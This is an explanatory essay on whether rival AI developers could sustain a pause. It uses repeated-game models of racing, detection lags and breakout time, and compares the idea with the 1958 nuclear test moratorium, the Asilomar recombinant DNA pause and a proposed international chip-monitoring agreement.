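At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would also prefer that, but thought it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* because it suggests that each company would slow down if its rivals did.

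Rivals will keep an agreement out of self-interest, even without a court or government to enforce it, if each would lose more than it gained by breaking it. For an AI company, that loss could come from its rivals no longer holding back.

### How the prospect of a race can prevent one

The two identical developers in the first example each received 0.42 if both waited, 0.40 if both deployed immediately and 0.80 if it deployed alone, so both deployed. Suppose they face that choice again with every new generation of the technology, and each values a payoff in the next generation at δ times the same payoff today. Suppose also that both follow a rule economists call a grim trigger, under which they wait as long as neither has deployed early, but after any early deployment they deploy immediately in every later generation.

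A developer that always waits gets 0.42 each time. A developer that breaks the agreement gets 0.80 once and 0.40 ever after. Waiting is at least as good if

0.42 ≥ (1 − δ) · 0.80 + δ · 0.40,

which means that δ must be at least 0.95. The developers have to care about the next generation almost as much as the present one, because racing costs them so little: each gets 0.40 instead of 0.42. If racing left each of them with only 0.20, a δ of 0.63 would be enough. The threat of a race works better the worse the race would be for both sides.

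The threat has to be credible, so a developer must want to race after its rival has cheated. It also has to learn of the breach soon enough to respond. Finally, the developers must not know which generation will be the last. If they did, neither could punish a breach in that generation, so both would deploy early. They would then have nothing to lose by cheating in the generation before it, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier generation, so the agreement would fail from the start.

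### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms that care only about profit will slow down to a safe pace without government intervention. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. Racing for one unit of time adds 1 to a firm's capability.

Safety knowledge makes capability safe up to a threshold, which rises at a steady speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while both firms are at or below the threshold. If either goes above it, a disaster can strike at any moment and end both firms' profits for good. The hazard rate depends only on how far the more capable firm is above the threshold. Even if both firms stop, systems above the threshold stay dangerous until safety knowledge catches up.

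A firm with capability A₁, facing a rival with capability A₂, earns profit at the rate

exp(αA₁ − βA₂), with α greater than β.

Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. If α is 2 and β is 1, a firm that adds 0.1 to its capability raises its own profit by 22% and cuts its rival's by about 10%. If both add 0.1, each earns about 11% more.

Suppose both firms start exactly at the threshold. If they pace, moving at speed g forever, their profits grow at g(α − β) and there is never a disaster. With a discount rate of r, each firm's expected payoff per unit of its current profit is

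P = 1 / (r − g(α − β)).

If they race, their profits grow faster, at α − β, but they may lose everything. When the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ, the payoff is

R = 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ).

In reality the danger may grow as firms get further ahead of safety knowledge. Fudenberg and Koh summarise a changing hazard by a single number, the effective hazard. It is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth exactly as much as it is worth with the changing one:

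effective hazard = 1/R − (r − α + β).

If the hazard really is constant, the effective hazard is simply λ.

### When racing, pacing or both can last

The outcome depends on how the effective hazard compares with the growth a firm gives up by pacing. The two boundaries are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, which equal 0.5 and 1 when α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5. The table also uses a discount rate of 3.

| Effective hazard | Payoff if both race | Payoff if both pace | What can last |
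|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Racing only |
| 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.40 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.40 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.40 | Pacing, but not universal racing |

Two firms that pace together give up growth of (1 − g)(α − β), or 0.5 here. If the hazard is lower than that, both earn more by racing, so the threat of a race can't deter either of them. But a hazard below 0.5 can still be frightening. At 0.3, the chance of a disaster within one unit of time is 26%, and if the firms race forever, a disaster is certain eventually.

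Between 0.5 and 1, both firms prefer pacing together to racing together, but racing is still the best reply to a rival that always races. A leader that slows down alone gives up growth of (1 − g)α, which is 1 here, because its rival's capability rises as fast as before. It also gains safety only until the rival catches up and races past the threshold. This resembles an assurance game, and the model does not determine whether the firms end up racing or pacing.

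Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a leader at the threshold and a follower 0.1 behind, at an effective hazard of 0.9. If the leader races immediately, it gets 0.345 per unit of its initial profit. If it slows down, it gets 0.340 when the follower catches up and keeps racing, and, by their formula, 0.370 when the follower catches up and then slows down too. So whether the leader waits depends on what it expects the follower to do after catching up.

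Suppose the hazard is above 1 and two equally capable firms each threaten to race whatever happens. If a firm believed the threat, it would race too, because slowing down alone would not reduce the risk, which would depend on its rival's capability. Tan's cancellation effect rests on the same reasoning. But Fudenberg and Koh require each firm's plan to be its best choice in every situation that could arise, including one in which it is ahead. A firm that is ahead controls the risk, and at this hazard it gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. The threat is therefore not credible, and universal racing is not an equilibrium.

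In the main version of the model, the firms can sustain pacing without a grim trigger. A firm that is behind races until it catches up, and the two firms pace when they are level at the threshold. A firm that breaks away therefore causes its rival to speed up just by being ahead. A grim trigger also works if the hazard never goes above the upper boundary, because the firms would then want to race after a breach.

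Repeated dealings can also support worse bargains. For some parameter values, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which the firms take turns, one racing while the other waits. Both earn more than they would by pacing, but they accept some risk of disaster.

Unequal rivals might also bargain for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being ahead are high, the gap between the two affects whether they can avoid a race.

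Fast growth makes restraint harder, because firms in a booming industry have more to lose by slowing down than firms in a mature one. Suppose racing would raise both firms' profits by 10% a year and pacing would halve that growth. The firms would prefer to pace together if the hazard were above 5% a year. But Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026. If profits grew at that rate indefinitely and pacing halved it, the hazard would have to exceed about 0.74 a year, which means a chance of disaster above 50% within a year. Such growth can't last, so the real boundary is probably far lower.

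Whether firms will pause also depends on how dangerous their systems already are. At a constant hazard of 0.7, with the other numbers as before, two level firms above the threshold will pause only if safety knowledge can catch up within about 0.07 units of time. If it would take longer, they prefer to race forever, because they would face the danger during the pause anyway. The accidents of 2026 suggest that AI companies may already be above the threshold. In this model, firms that follow the advice to develop a capability quickly and pause afterwards could end up too far ahead of safety knowledge to want to pause.

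### Patience and faster safety progress

Patient firms are more willing to pace if the danger grows during a race, because they give more weight to the later part, when the danger is greatest. In the example with a leader and a follower, the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, and the effective hazard is 0.9 when r is 3. If the firms are more patient and r is 1.5, the effective hazard rises to about 1.26, so universal racing is no longer an equilibrium. With a constant hazard, patience doesn't change the boundaries, because the race is equally dangerous at every stage.

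Faster safety progress lowers both boundaries because it reduces the growth that firms give up by pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the lower boundary falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the upper boundary falls from 1 to 0.5. At a constant hazard of 0.7, this change rules out universal racing.

Safety progress may not be enough by itself to sustain a pause, however. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety knowledge advances almost as fast as the firms can. Racing firms then get ahead of safety knowledge only slowly, which makes racing less profitable relative to pacing, but also less dangerous.

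### Progress that a rival cannot see

So far, each firm could immediately see what the other was doing. Real AI companies have unreleased models, so a rival may learn of a breach only months later. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag L between a firm developing a capability and deploying it. Until deployment, the capability earns nothing, endangers nobody and stays hidden from the rival.

Suppose both firms have been pacing and one secretly starts to race. Its rival goes on pacing for a time L, then notices and races too. By then the cheating firm has built a lead of (1 − g)L, and it keeps that lead for good because both now move at full speed. With a constant hazard, cheating is worth

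B(L) = ∫₀ᴸ exp(−(r − α + βg + λ)s) ds + exp(β(1 − g)L) · ∫_L^∞ exp(−(r − α + β + λ)s) ds.

The first integral covers the time when the rival is still pacing. The second covers the race that follows, and the factor in front of it is the lasting benefit of the lead. Pacing holds only if B(L) is no greater than P. The longest lag that meets this condition is L*, where B(L*) = P.

With r at 3 and the other numbers as before, P is 0.4 and the integrals simplify to

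B(L) = (1 − x) / (1.5 + λ) + x / (2 + λ), where x = exp(−(1.5 + λ)L).

Setting this equal to 0.4 gives x = 0.8(1 − λ)(2 + λ), and therefore

L* = −ln[0.8(1 − λ)(2 + λ)] / (1.5 + λ).

At a hazard of 0.7, x is 0.648 and L* is about 0.20. At 0.9, x is 0.232 and L* is about 0.61. Putting the first result back into the formula confirms it, since the cheating firm gets 0.16 before its rival reacts and 0.24 afterwards, for a total of 0.40.

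The more dangerous the technology, the longer the detection lag firms can tolerate. At a hazard of 0.9, a firm gets 0.40 from pacing, 0.345 from cheating if its rival notices at once, and 0.417 from cheating if its rival never notices. Cheating is therefore attractive only if it stays hidden for long enough. If the hazard is 1 or more, a firm gains nothing by cheating even if its rival never notices, so pacing can hold at any lag. If the hazard is below 0.5, pacing fails even with no lag.

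Patience helps here even when the hazard is constant. At a hazard of 0.7, lowering r from 3 to 1.5 raises L* from about 0.20 to 0.47, because a more patient firm cares more about the dangerous race that its cheating would start.

A unit of time has no fixed length in the model. If one unit were ten years, racing would raise both firms' profits by 10% a year, a hazard of 0.7 would mean 7% a year, and L* would be about two years. If everything happened ten times as fast, L* would be a little over two months. Rivals in a fast-moving industry therefore have to discover breaches sooner.

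Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside AI companies could shorten the lag by tracking models before release. In this model, Amodei's and Altman's promises to admit such evaluators could make a later promise to slow down believable. That would require the evaluators to be free to tell competitors, or at least the public, that a company had sped up.

Visibility alone doesn't guarantee a pause. In the version with a lag, Fudenberg and Koh use a weaker definition of equilibrium, which tests each firm's plan only from the starting position. Under that definition, racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, however high the hazard, because a firm that is sure its rival will race gains nothing by slowing down.

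### A pause that gets harder to keep

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that cheats advances at the same speed no matter when it starts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) points out that computing power would probably keep growing during a pause, so a country that cheated later could advance faster.

In Gan's example, two countries, one six months behind the other, agree to stop raising capability while continuing safety research. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if they race openly. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if its rival finds out too late, and 1.0 if the rival finds out in time and restarts. So a country gains nothing on average by cheating if the chance of timely discovery is at least 32%. An agreement can therefore be stable even if about two thirds of attempts to cheat would succeed.

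In Gan's example, a follower that cheated at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader. After one year it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. As this time shrinks, the leader needs more monitoring to keep the same chance of detecting cheating. But neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement, so monitoring becomes too expensive after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents an agreement from the start.

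These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, and the catch-up time comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The dates also depend on the assumption that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the start of a 36-month pause overtakes the halted leader, but the leader still reaches the most advanced level first after it restarts.

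The AI Futures Project has proposed that the United States and China pause for five years from 2035. Whatever the exact numbers, if their computing power kept growing throughout, monitoring that was fast enough in the first year might be too slow by the fifth. Limits on new computing power would keep monitoring adequate for longer.

### Why transparency helps in one model and harms in another

In their 2013 model, Armstrong and colleagues find that teams usually take more risks when they know each other's capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh find that seeing a rival's progress makes restraint easier. The results differ mainly because the two models allow different responses.

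In the 2013 model, teams choose their precautions once, so nobody can punish a leader that cuts precautions to stay ahead of a close rival. In the 2026 model, firms choose repeatedly, so they can use information about a rival to check whether it is still holding back. Each firm knows that the other will see a breach and respond, so both have a reason not to cheat.

Whether sharing information helps sustain a pause also depends on what companies share. A company could let evaluators confirm that it is keeping to an agreed speed without revealing exactly how capable its best model is. Rivals would then know enough to keep holding back, but less about how hard they would have to push to win. If companies publish their capabilities without any agreement to hold back, they may only learn that the race is close, which can speed it up.

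More transparency is not always better, even when rivals can respond. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that cannot restart once they stop, and that learn of a rival's stop after a random delay. If news travels too slowly, both firms may race until disaster strikes, because neither expects the other to notice its stop in time. Sufficiently fast news solves this problem.

However, suppose each firm also suspects that its rival might be the kind that never stops. If that suspicion is moderate, somewhat faster news about the rival can make a pause harder to start, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first. If the news comes faster still, stopping first becomes safe again.

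AI companies probably resemble the repeated model more closely for now. They release new AI systems several times a year, test each other's products and can adjust their plans. This would change if one company came close to a system that could improve itself so quickly that nobody could catch up. The threat of a future race would not deter a company that expects to have won by then, and learning that a rival is close behind could make it hurry, as in the 2013 model.

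### How the missing pieces would change the result

Fudenberg and Koh's model has no such finish line, which makes restraint look easier than it may be. A lead raises profits but never ends the competition, so firms always have a later race to fear. The model also has only two firms, and no others can enter. More firms wouldn't necessarily ruin an arrangement if they could all see each other. Fudenberg and Koh note that one of their results for perfect visibility, an upper limit on how far firms go before they stop, extends to any number of firms.

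Outsiders are a bigger problem, because they have not agreed to pause. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 study that found 72 projects to build artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those projects can have had nearly as much computing power as the leading companies, but one that kept racing could limit how long the leaders were willing to wait.

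Leaders may be able to slow down more than they think. In Gan's model, the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader, and these run out when the leader stops. The leader could stay ahead by spending just under 1% of its computing power on making its AI more capable, compared with 50% at full speed. The 81% comes from the model's assumptions about how quickly a follower catches up, not from measurement. The leader could slow down much less if the follower had stronger research of its own.

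The assumption that firms agree about the risk also makes pacing look easier than it is, since one optimist can be enough to start a race. A firm that believes the hazard is 0.3 expects a payoff of 0.43 if both race and 0.40 if both pace, so the threat of a race doesn't deter it, even if its rival puts the hazard at 0.9. The firms must also agree on where the safety threshold is, or one may think the other has breached it with work the other considers permitted.

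The model assumes that safety knowledge advances at the same speed whatever the firms do, which could make pacing look either harder or easier to sustain than it is. If a pause freed researchers and computing power for safety work, g would rise and pacing would become easier to sustain. In Gan's example, an agreement that commits both countries to the same safety research lasts 25.5 months instead of 18.9. But g could also fall, either because firms leave safety research to each other, since both benefit from what either learns, or because researchers need more capable models to make progress, as Amodei believes they did in 2023. If g fell from 0.5 to 0.25, the boundaries would rise to 0.75 and 1.5, and firms facing a hazard of 0.7 would go back to racing.

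Assuming that firms count only their lost profits makes pacing look harder than it would be for people who also care about their own or others' lives. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would be more willing to pace if they counted any of the harm to society. Suppose each firm counted a disaster as an extra loss equal to the firm's value when pacing. At a hazard of 0.3, the payoff from racing would fall from 0.43 to 0.38, below the 0.40 from pacing. A firm that counted the lives its technology might save would be more inclined to race.

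Firms that do care only about profit may sustain a pause but start it too late for everyone else. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, the hazard grows as capability rises and ends when both firms stop. If capability doesn't affect how the firms divide the market, both stop after running a 22% risk of disaster. If a more capable firm wins a larger share, the total risk before they stop can reach 78%, even though each firm immediately sees what the other does.

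## How a pause is monitored: nuclear tests, recombinant DNA and AI

A pause between self-interested rivals can hold only if each side would discover a breach in time to respond. Models represent the delay before discovery as a number, but in practice it depends on instruments, inspectors and informants. The nuclear powers argued about all of these when they stopped testing weapons in 1958. Biologists who paused some genetic experiments in 1974 had almost no monitoring and hardly needed it. A pause in AI would probably need more monitoring than either of those pauses.

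### How the nuclear test moratorium began

By the mid-1950s, fallout had turned many people against nuclear tests. Fallout from the Castle Bravo test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and one man on board died. The Soviet Union wanted to stop testing first and arrange monitoring later, because it feared that inspectors would spy. The United States wanted monitoring first, because it thought a closed society could test in secret and pull ahead.

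On 31 March 1958 the Soviet government announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, note that the Soviets had finished a large series of tests nine days earlier, while the Americans were about to begin one. President Eisenhower dismissed the offer as a gimmick but proposed that technical experts meet to study how to monitor a ban.

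Experts from eight countries met in Geneva that July and August. They agreed that instruments could easily detect explosions in the air or under water. Underground explosions were much harder to detect, because the only sign of a well-buried one is shaking ground, which earthquakes also cause. The experts also had data from only one such explosion, an American test called Rainier, which had a yield of 1.7 kilotons (the energy of 1,700 tons of TNT).

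Seismologists knew one way to tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up, whereas in an earthquake it first moves down at some stations. Several stations therefore had to record the start of the signal clearly, and smaller explosions required more stations.

| Proposal | Monitoring posts | What it was meant to achieve |
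|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 100–110 | Detect explosions in the air, with existing earthquake stations for the rest |
| American | About 650 | Identify 90% of underground events of 1 kiloton or more |
| British | 160–170 on land, plus 10 ships | Identify 90% of underground events of 5 kilotons or more |

The conference recommended a system of monitoring posts based on the British proposal. The posts would be between 1,000 and more than 3,500 kilometres apart, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report*. Inspectors might have to visit the sites of the remaining 10% of events, which the Soviet experts put at 20 a year and the Americans at 100. The West wanted to investigate every suspicious event, while the Soviet Union wanted a veto over inspections.

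The day after the conference ended, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October, when negotiations on a treaty would begin. All three nuclear powers then ran as many tests as they could in the remaining two months. The moratorium started without the monitoring posts, which were never built.

### The big hole

The Geneva estimates soon looked too optimistic. In January 1959, American negotiators told their Soviet counterparts that new underground tests in Nevada had produced weaker signals than expected. The recommended network would reliably identify only explosions above about 20 kilotons, rather than 5. James Fisk, who had led the American experts at Geneva, considered the new data much more reliable than the Rainier data, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told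 Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look just like 5-kiloton explosions.

Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, worked out how a country might hide a test. If a bomb goes off in a large enough underground cavity, the rock around it springs back instead of being crushed, and much less energy escapes as seismic waves. Latter calculated that this could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. A government panel thought a tenfold reduction in apparent yield was more likely, which would still make a 50-kiloton bomb look like a 5-kiloton one.

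Hans Bethe, who supported a test ban, helped present the theory to the Soviet delegation. He recalled that the Russians seemed stunned to learn that Americans thought them capable of cheating on "a massive scale". They asked why a country that wanted an agreement was spending money on ways to get around it.

Digging such a hole was difficult even for a country with no need to hide the work. In 1962 the United States planned a cavity for a tiny explosion of 100 tons and expected the project to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 it had spent more than that and had not started construction.

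Many of the other fears were also exaggerated. By the early 1970s, seismologists had found that almost no Soviet or Chinese earthquakes resembled 5-kiloton explosions. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard the United States wanted, even without the Geneva network. But officials in 1959 could not have known this, and better seismology would not have settled how many inspectors the Soviet Union would admit.

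The negotiators also found it hard to agree on a limit that meant the same thing everywhere. In February 1960 the United States proposed to allow underground tests too small to cause a seismic magnitude of 4.75. American experts estimated the yield Y in kilotons from the magnitude m with the formula

m = 3.9 + (2/3) · log₁₀ Y,

which gives about 19 kilotons at the proposed limit. Later measurements gave m = 3.92 + 0.81 · log₁₀ Y for the Nevada test site and m = 4.45 + 0.75 · log₁₀ Y for the main Soviet one. The real limits would have been about 11 kilotons in Nevada but only 2.5 in the Soviet Union, because different rock transmits the shock differently.

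### How the moratorium ended

The technical talks of late 1959 ended without a joint statement. On 29 December Eisenhower announced that the United States would consider itself free to resume testing from the new year, but would give notice before doing so. The Soviet Union had said it would not test unless the West did. Both sides voluntarily continued the pause for another twenty months.

France had not promised to stop testing, and in February 1960 it exploded its first bomb, in Algeria, with a yield of 60 to 70 kilotons. Soviet negotiators later accused the United States of prolonging the talks so that France could do weapons research for the whole Western alliance.

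On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union began its largest test series so far, citing the French tests and the crisis over Berlin. It had clearly been preparing for some time. In October it exploded the most powerful bomb ever tested. Western experts estimated its yield at 58 megatons. The United States carried out a small underground test within two weeks of the start of the Soviet series, but did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962. During the moratorium, its weapons laboratories had not even been allowed to buy cable, in case this looked like preparation for a test. A panel led by Bethe found that Soviet weapons had improved considerably and that much of the early research had taken place during the pause.

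A network of seismographs would not have prevented this. The Soviet Union prepared in its laboratories, where no seismograph could detect anything, and then tested openly. To protect itself, the United States would have had to monitor the preparations or keep its own test programme ready.

After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the American and Soviet governments were more eager for a test ban treaty, but they still disagreed about inspections. President Kennedy asked for 8 to 10 a year in the Soviet Union, and Khrushchev offered 2 or 3. In July 1963 they settled for a ban on tests in the air, in space and under water. The Limited Test Ban Treaty required no inspectors or monitoring posts, because each country could detect such tests from outside the other's territory with its own instruments. The American chiefs of staff made their support conditional on a large underground test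 programme and the means to resume tests in the air.

The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but it didn't slow the development of weapons. The powers had banned the tests they could see from afar, and they moved their work underground, where they couldn't monitor each other from a distance. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

### Why biologists kept their pause

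Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and two colleagues joined the DNA of a monkey virus to a piece of DNA containing bacterial genes. Researchers soon learned to put DNA from almost any organism into bacteria, which copied it. Some feared they might accidentally turn harmless microbes into ones that resisted antibiotics, made toxins or caused cancer.

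Berg and a small group of colleagues published a letter in *Science* on 26 July 1974. They asked scientists to postpone certain experiments until an international conference had assessed the hazards and researchers had developed ways to contain them. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium.

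The conference took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. About 150 scientists attended, as well as lawyers, officials and journalists. The scientists had little data on the risks but decided, over some strong objections, that the research should continue under strict rules. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's largest public funder of medical research, issued detailed guidelines. These required riskier experiments to use more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria, and banned a few kinds of experiment. Other countries adopted similar rules.

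The recombinant DNA pause held mainly because nobody gained much by breaking it. The technique was only a few years old, as Katja Grace notes in her study of the Asilomar conference, so few laboratories could use it. Some of its main developers had signed the letter calling for the pause. Many laboratories depended on the same public funders, who could refuse to pay for forbidden work. There was almost no industry yet, so a laboratory that waited lost no customers. A scientist who cheated could take credit only by publishing, which would have revealed the breach.

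The pause was also short, and the letter set out what would end it. Everyone could expect to return to work after a conference only months away. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Berg (2004) writes that the participants wanted the science to go ahead and did not want outsiders to write the rules. Cautious scientists therefore had a selfish reason to cooperate, as American nuclear utilities later did when they began to inspect one another.

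The claim that everyone complied holds at best for scientists who worked in the open. Around the time of the moratorium, the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat, a secret organisation that went on to use genetic engineering in biological weapons research. Nobody could check whether its laboratories complied.

Critics of Asilomar object that the organisers left out biological warfare and the ethics of altering plants, animals and people. Berg replies that most of these uses were still far off and a three-day meeting had to focus on the immediate danger to health. Others object that scientists were judging their own work. An essay republished by the Center for Genetics and Society argues that this kind of self-regulation wins public acceptance at first but eventually breeds distrust.

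The dangers also turned out to be much smaller than many people feared. Berg writes that scientists have since done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. Asilomar shows that researchers can pause while they assess a risk, but because the risk proved small, it is a poor test of whether their precautions would work against a serious one. Berg doubts that the same approach would succeed where economic self-interest is strong. AI companies are also few in number, but they lack most of the biologists' other advantages.

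### What monitors could see in AI

The most detailed plan for monitoring an AI pause comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) starts with computer chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised, expensive chips that only a few companies can make. Governments could count new chips as they leave the factory, but they would have to look for existing ones through sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence and tips from employees.

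Large data centres are also hard to hide because they use so much electricity. But power use doesn't show what the chips are doing, since a data centre training a new model can look much like one answering customers' questions with an old one. Scher and colleagues therefore want inspectors to have continuing physical access to the chips, at least until engineers develop tamper-resistant devices that can report how a chip is being used.

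Monitors would also need to watch people. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers have the skills to advance frontier AI. Governments could interview them and protect those who report violations. Evaluators working inside companies could compare a company's claims with its training schedule, and Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit such evaluators.

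Monitoring an AI pause would be more like monitoring the comprehensive test ban that failed than the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. Each government could detect a nuclear explosion in the air from its own territory, but an inspector probably has to enter the building to learn what a chip is computing. The Soviet Union would not accept more than three inspections a year, and the AI proposal asks the United States and China to accept inspectors permanently.

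### The terms of the proposed agreement

The draft agreement would forbid anyone to develop superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody knows how much training would produce such a system, the draft limits the number of arithmetic operations used in training. It measures chips against Nvidia's H100.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
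| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Ban |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Approval, monitoring and approved methods only |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Further training of an older model with more than 10²³ operations | Ban |
| Holding chips equal to more than 16 H100s | Monitored facilities only |
| Research towards superintelligence, or research that would defeat the monitoring | Ban |

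Some companies had already trained models with more operations than the upper limit allows. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times the limit to train its R1 model. People could keep using existing models, and companies could keep developing specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

The United States and China would lead a council that governs the agreement, and other powerful states could join. Members would refuse to sell AI chips and chip-making equipment to countries that stayed out. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and eventually take stronger action to disrupt the project. Unlike the nuclear powers in 1960, members would have a plan for an outsider like France, but carrying it out could require force.

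The agreement might last for decades. Conditions for ending it could include years of success by researchers in making AI behave as intended, agreement among experts that the methods work, and strong protection against misuse. These conditions are much harder to judge than those in the Berg letter, which asked for a conference and some laboratory procedures. A government that wanted to leave early could claim that researchers had already met them.

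Scher and colleagues admit that the plan would give up useful technology, surrender the American lead and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. It would also give governments powers they could abuse, although the plan's supporters think a company or state with superintelligence would be a greater threat to freedom. They said in 2025 that governments did not yet have the political will for such an agreement, so they also describe smaller steps that could build towards it.

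### What monitors could miss, and breakout time

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would fit in an ordinary office. They can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. Running at half that speed on average, they would take about two weeks to reach the amount of computation at which monitoring begins and four years to reach the amount that is banned, so a single small cluster is not much of a threat at first.

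The danger grows because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed falls by a factor of three every year. A training limit of 10²⁴ operations would allow more capable models each year, similar to how a seismic limit of magnitude 4.75 allowed larger bombs in some kinds of rock than in others. Much of this research needs few chips and could go unnoticed.

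Breakout time is how quickly a cheater could gain a decisive advantage after it starts to break an agreement. Suppose that a decisive system takes C operations to train today, that methods improve by a factor of a each year, and that the cheater can perform S operations a year. If it starts after t years of the pause, its breakout time is

T = C / (S · aᵗ).

The table uses a = 3. In the first case, a small group secretly uses 16 chips to train a model that would take 10²⁴ operations today. In the second, whose numbers are invented, a country openly leaves the agreement with 100,000 chips and needs 10²⁷ operations. All the chips run at half speed.

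| Start of the breach | 16 hidden chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 4 years | 7.7 months |
| After 1 year | 16 months | 2.6 months |
| After 2 years | 5.3 months | 26 days |
| After 3 years | 54 days | 9 days |

If the other countries needed three months to notice and respond to the second breach, they would be too late once the pause had lasted about ten months. If limits on research slowed the improvement in methods to a factor of 1.5 a year, they would reach that point after about two years and four months. This is the main reason Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as training, although they call such restrictions "normally a bad idea". The formula is rough because it leaves out the experiments a cheater would need and any growth in the cheater's supply of chips.

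Progress can also come in jumps. One study estimates that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing required by a factor of about seven. A secret discovery of that size would reduce the country's initial breakout time from 7.7 months to about one month. An approach to AI that needed far fewer chips might escape the monitoring altogether.

A cheater could also steal a trained model, skipping the most expensive stage of training, and then improve it. With sixteen chips, the cheater could reach the draft's limit for further training in about five months. Copying the weights leaves no trace in chip sales or power use, so monitoring works only if companies also protect their models from theft.

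Governments could lengthen breakout time by dismantling the chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues think a cheater might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but people would lose the AI they already use. Delaying a pause shortens breakout time. If companies build AI that can do much of the work of AI research before a pause begins, monitors will have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that AI could not yet build its successor without people but might be able to soon.

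### Whether safety needs months or years

On 1 December 2026, a day after Amodei published the second part of his essay, the AI Futures Project published a reply. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) called the essay a step in the right direction but disagreed with Amodei about how much time safety needs and about China.

Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He worries about authoritarian states, but he also expects great benefits from AI and believes companies can build it safely, although he says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. He wants the United States to work with China on safety while continuing to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips.

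Lifland thinks researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to make superintelligence safe. He expects making the risk very small to take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that the two countries probably need an agreement. He would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it was serious, and then negotiate. He mentions two possible agreements, including the draft by Scher and colleagues. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

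A simple calculation supports Lifland's point about the lead. Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead and slows to half speed while China continues at full speed. China catches up after 24 months. The United States makes 12 months of progress in that time, so it gains 12 extra months for safety work. If it stops completely, China catches up after 12 months, and the gain is the same. However the United States slows down, it can't gain more time than its lead unless China slows down too. Amodei puts that lead at 6 to 12 months at most, and has suggested that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger.

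Chinese developers might slow down without an agreement if they depend on American ideas or chips. That would help Amodei's plan, and it is one argument for export controls. But the controls could also make China less willing to accept inspectors. Neither Amodei nor Lifland can know how China would respond to an American pause. The Soviet offer of March 1958 suggests that the timing of an offer to pause matters. Eisenhower distrusted it because the Soviet Union had just finished its own tests, yet he offered a suspension himself less than five months later.

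Lifland replied that, in his group's model, a six-week delay in pretraining like the one Anthropic announced would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days if other research continued. He thinks the real delay would be slightly longer. If the estimate is roughly right, an agreement that covered only large training runs would leave out most of what makes AI advance. The AI Futures Project prefers to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, which monitors would have to measure inside the companies.

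### Talks between the United States and China

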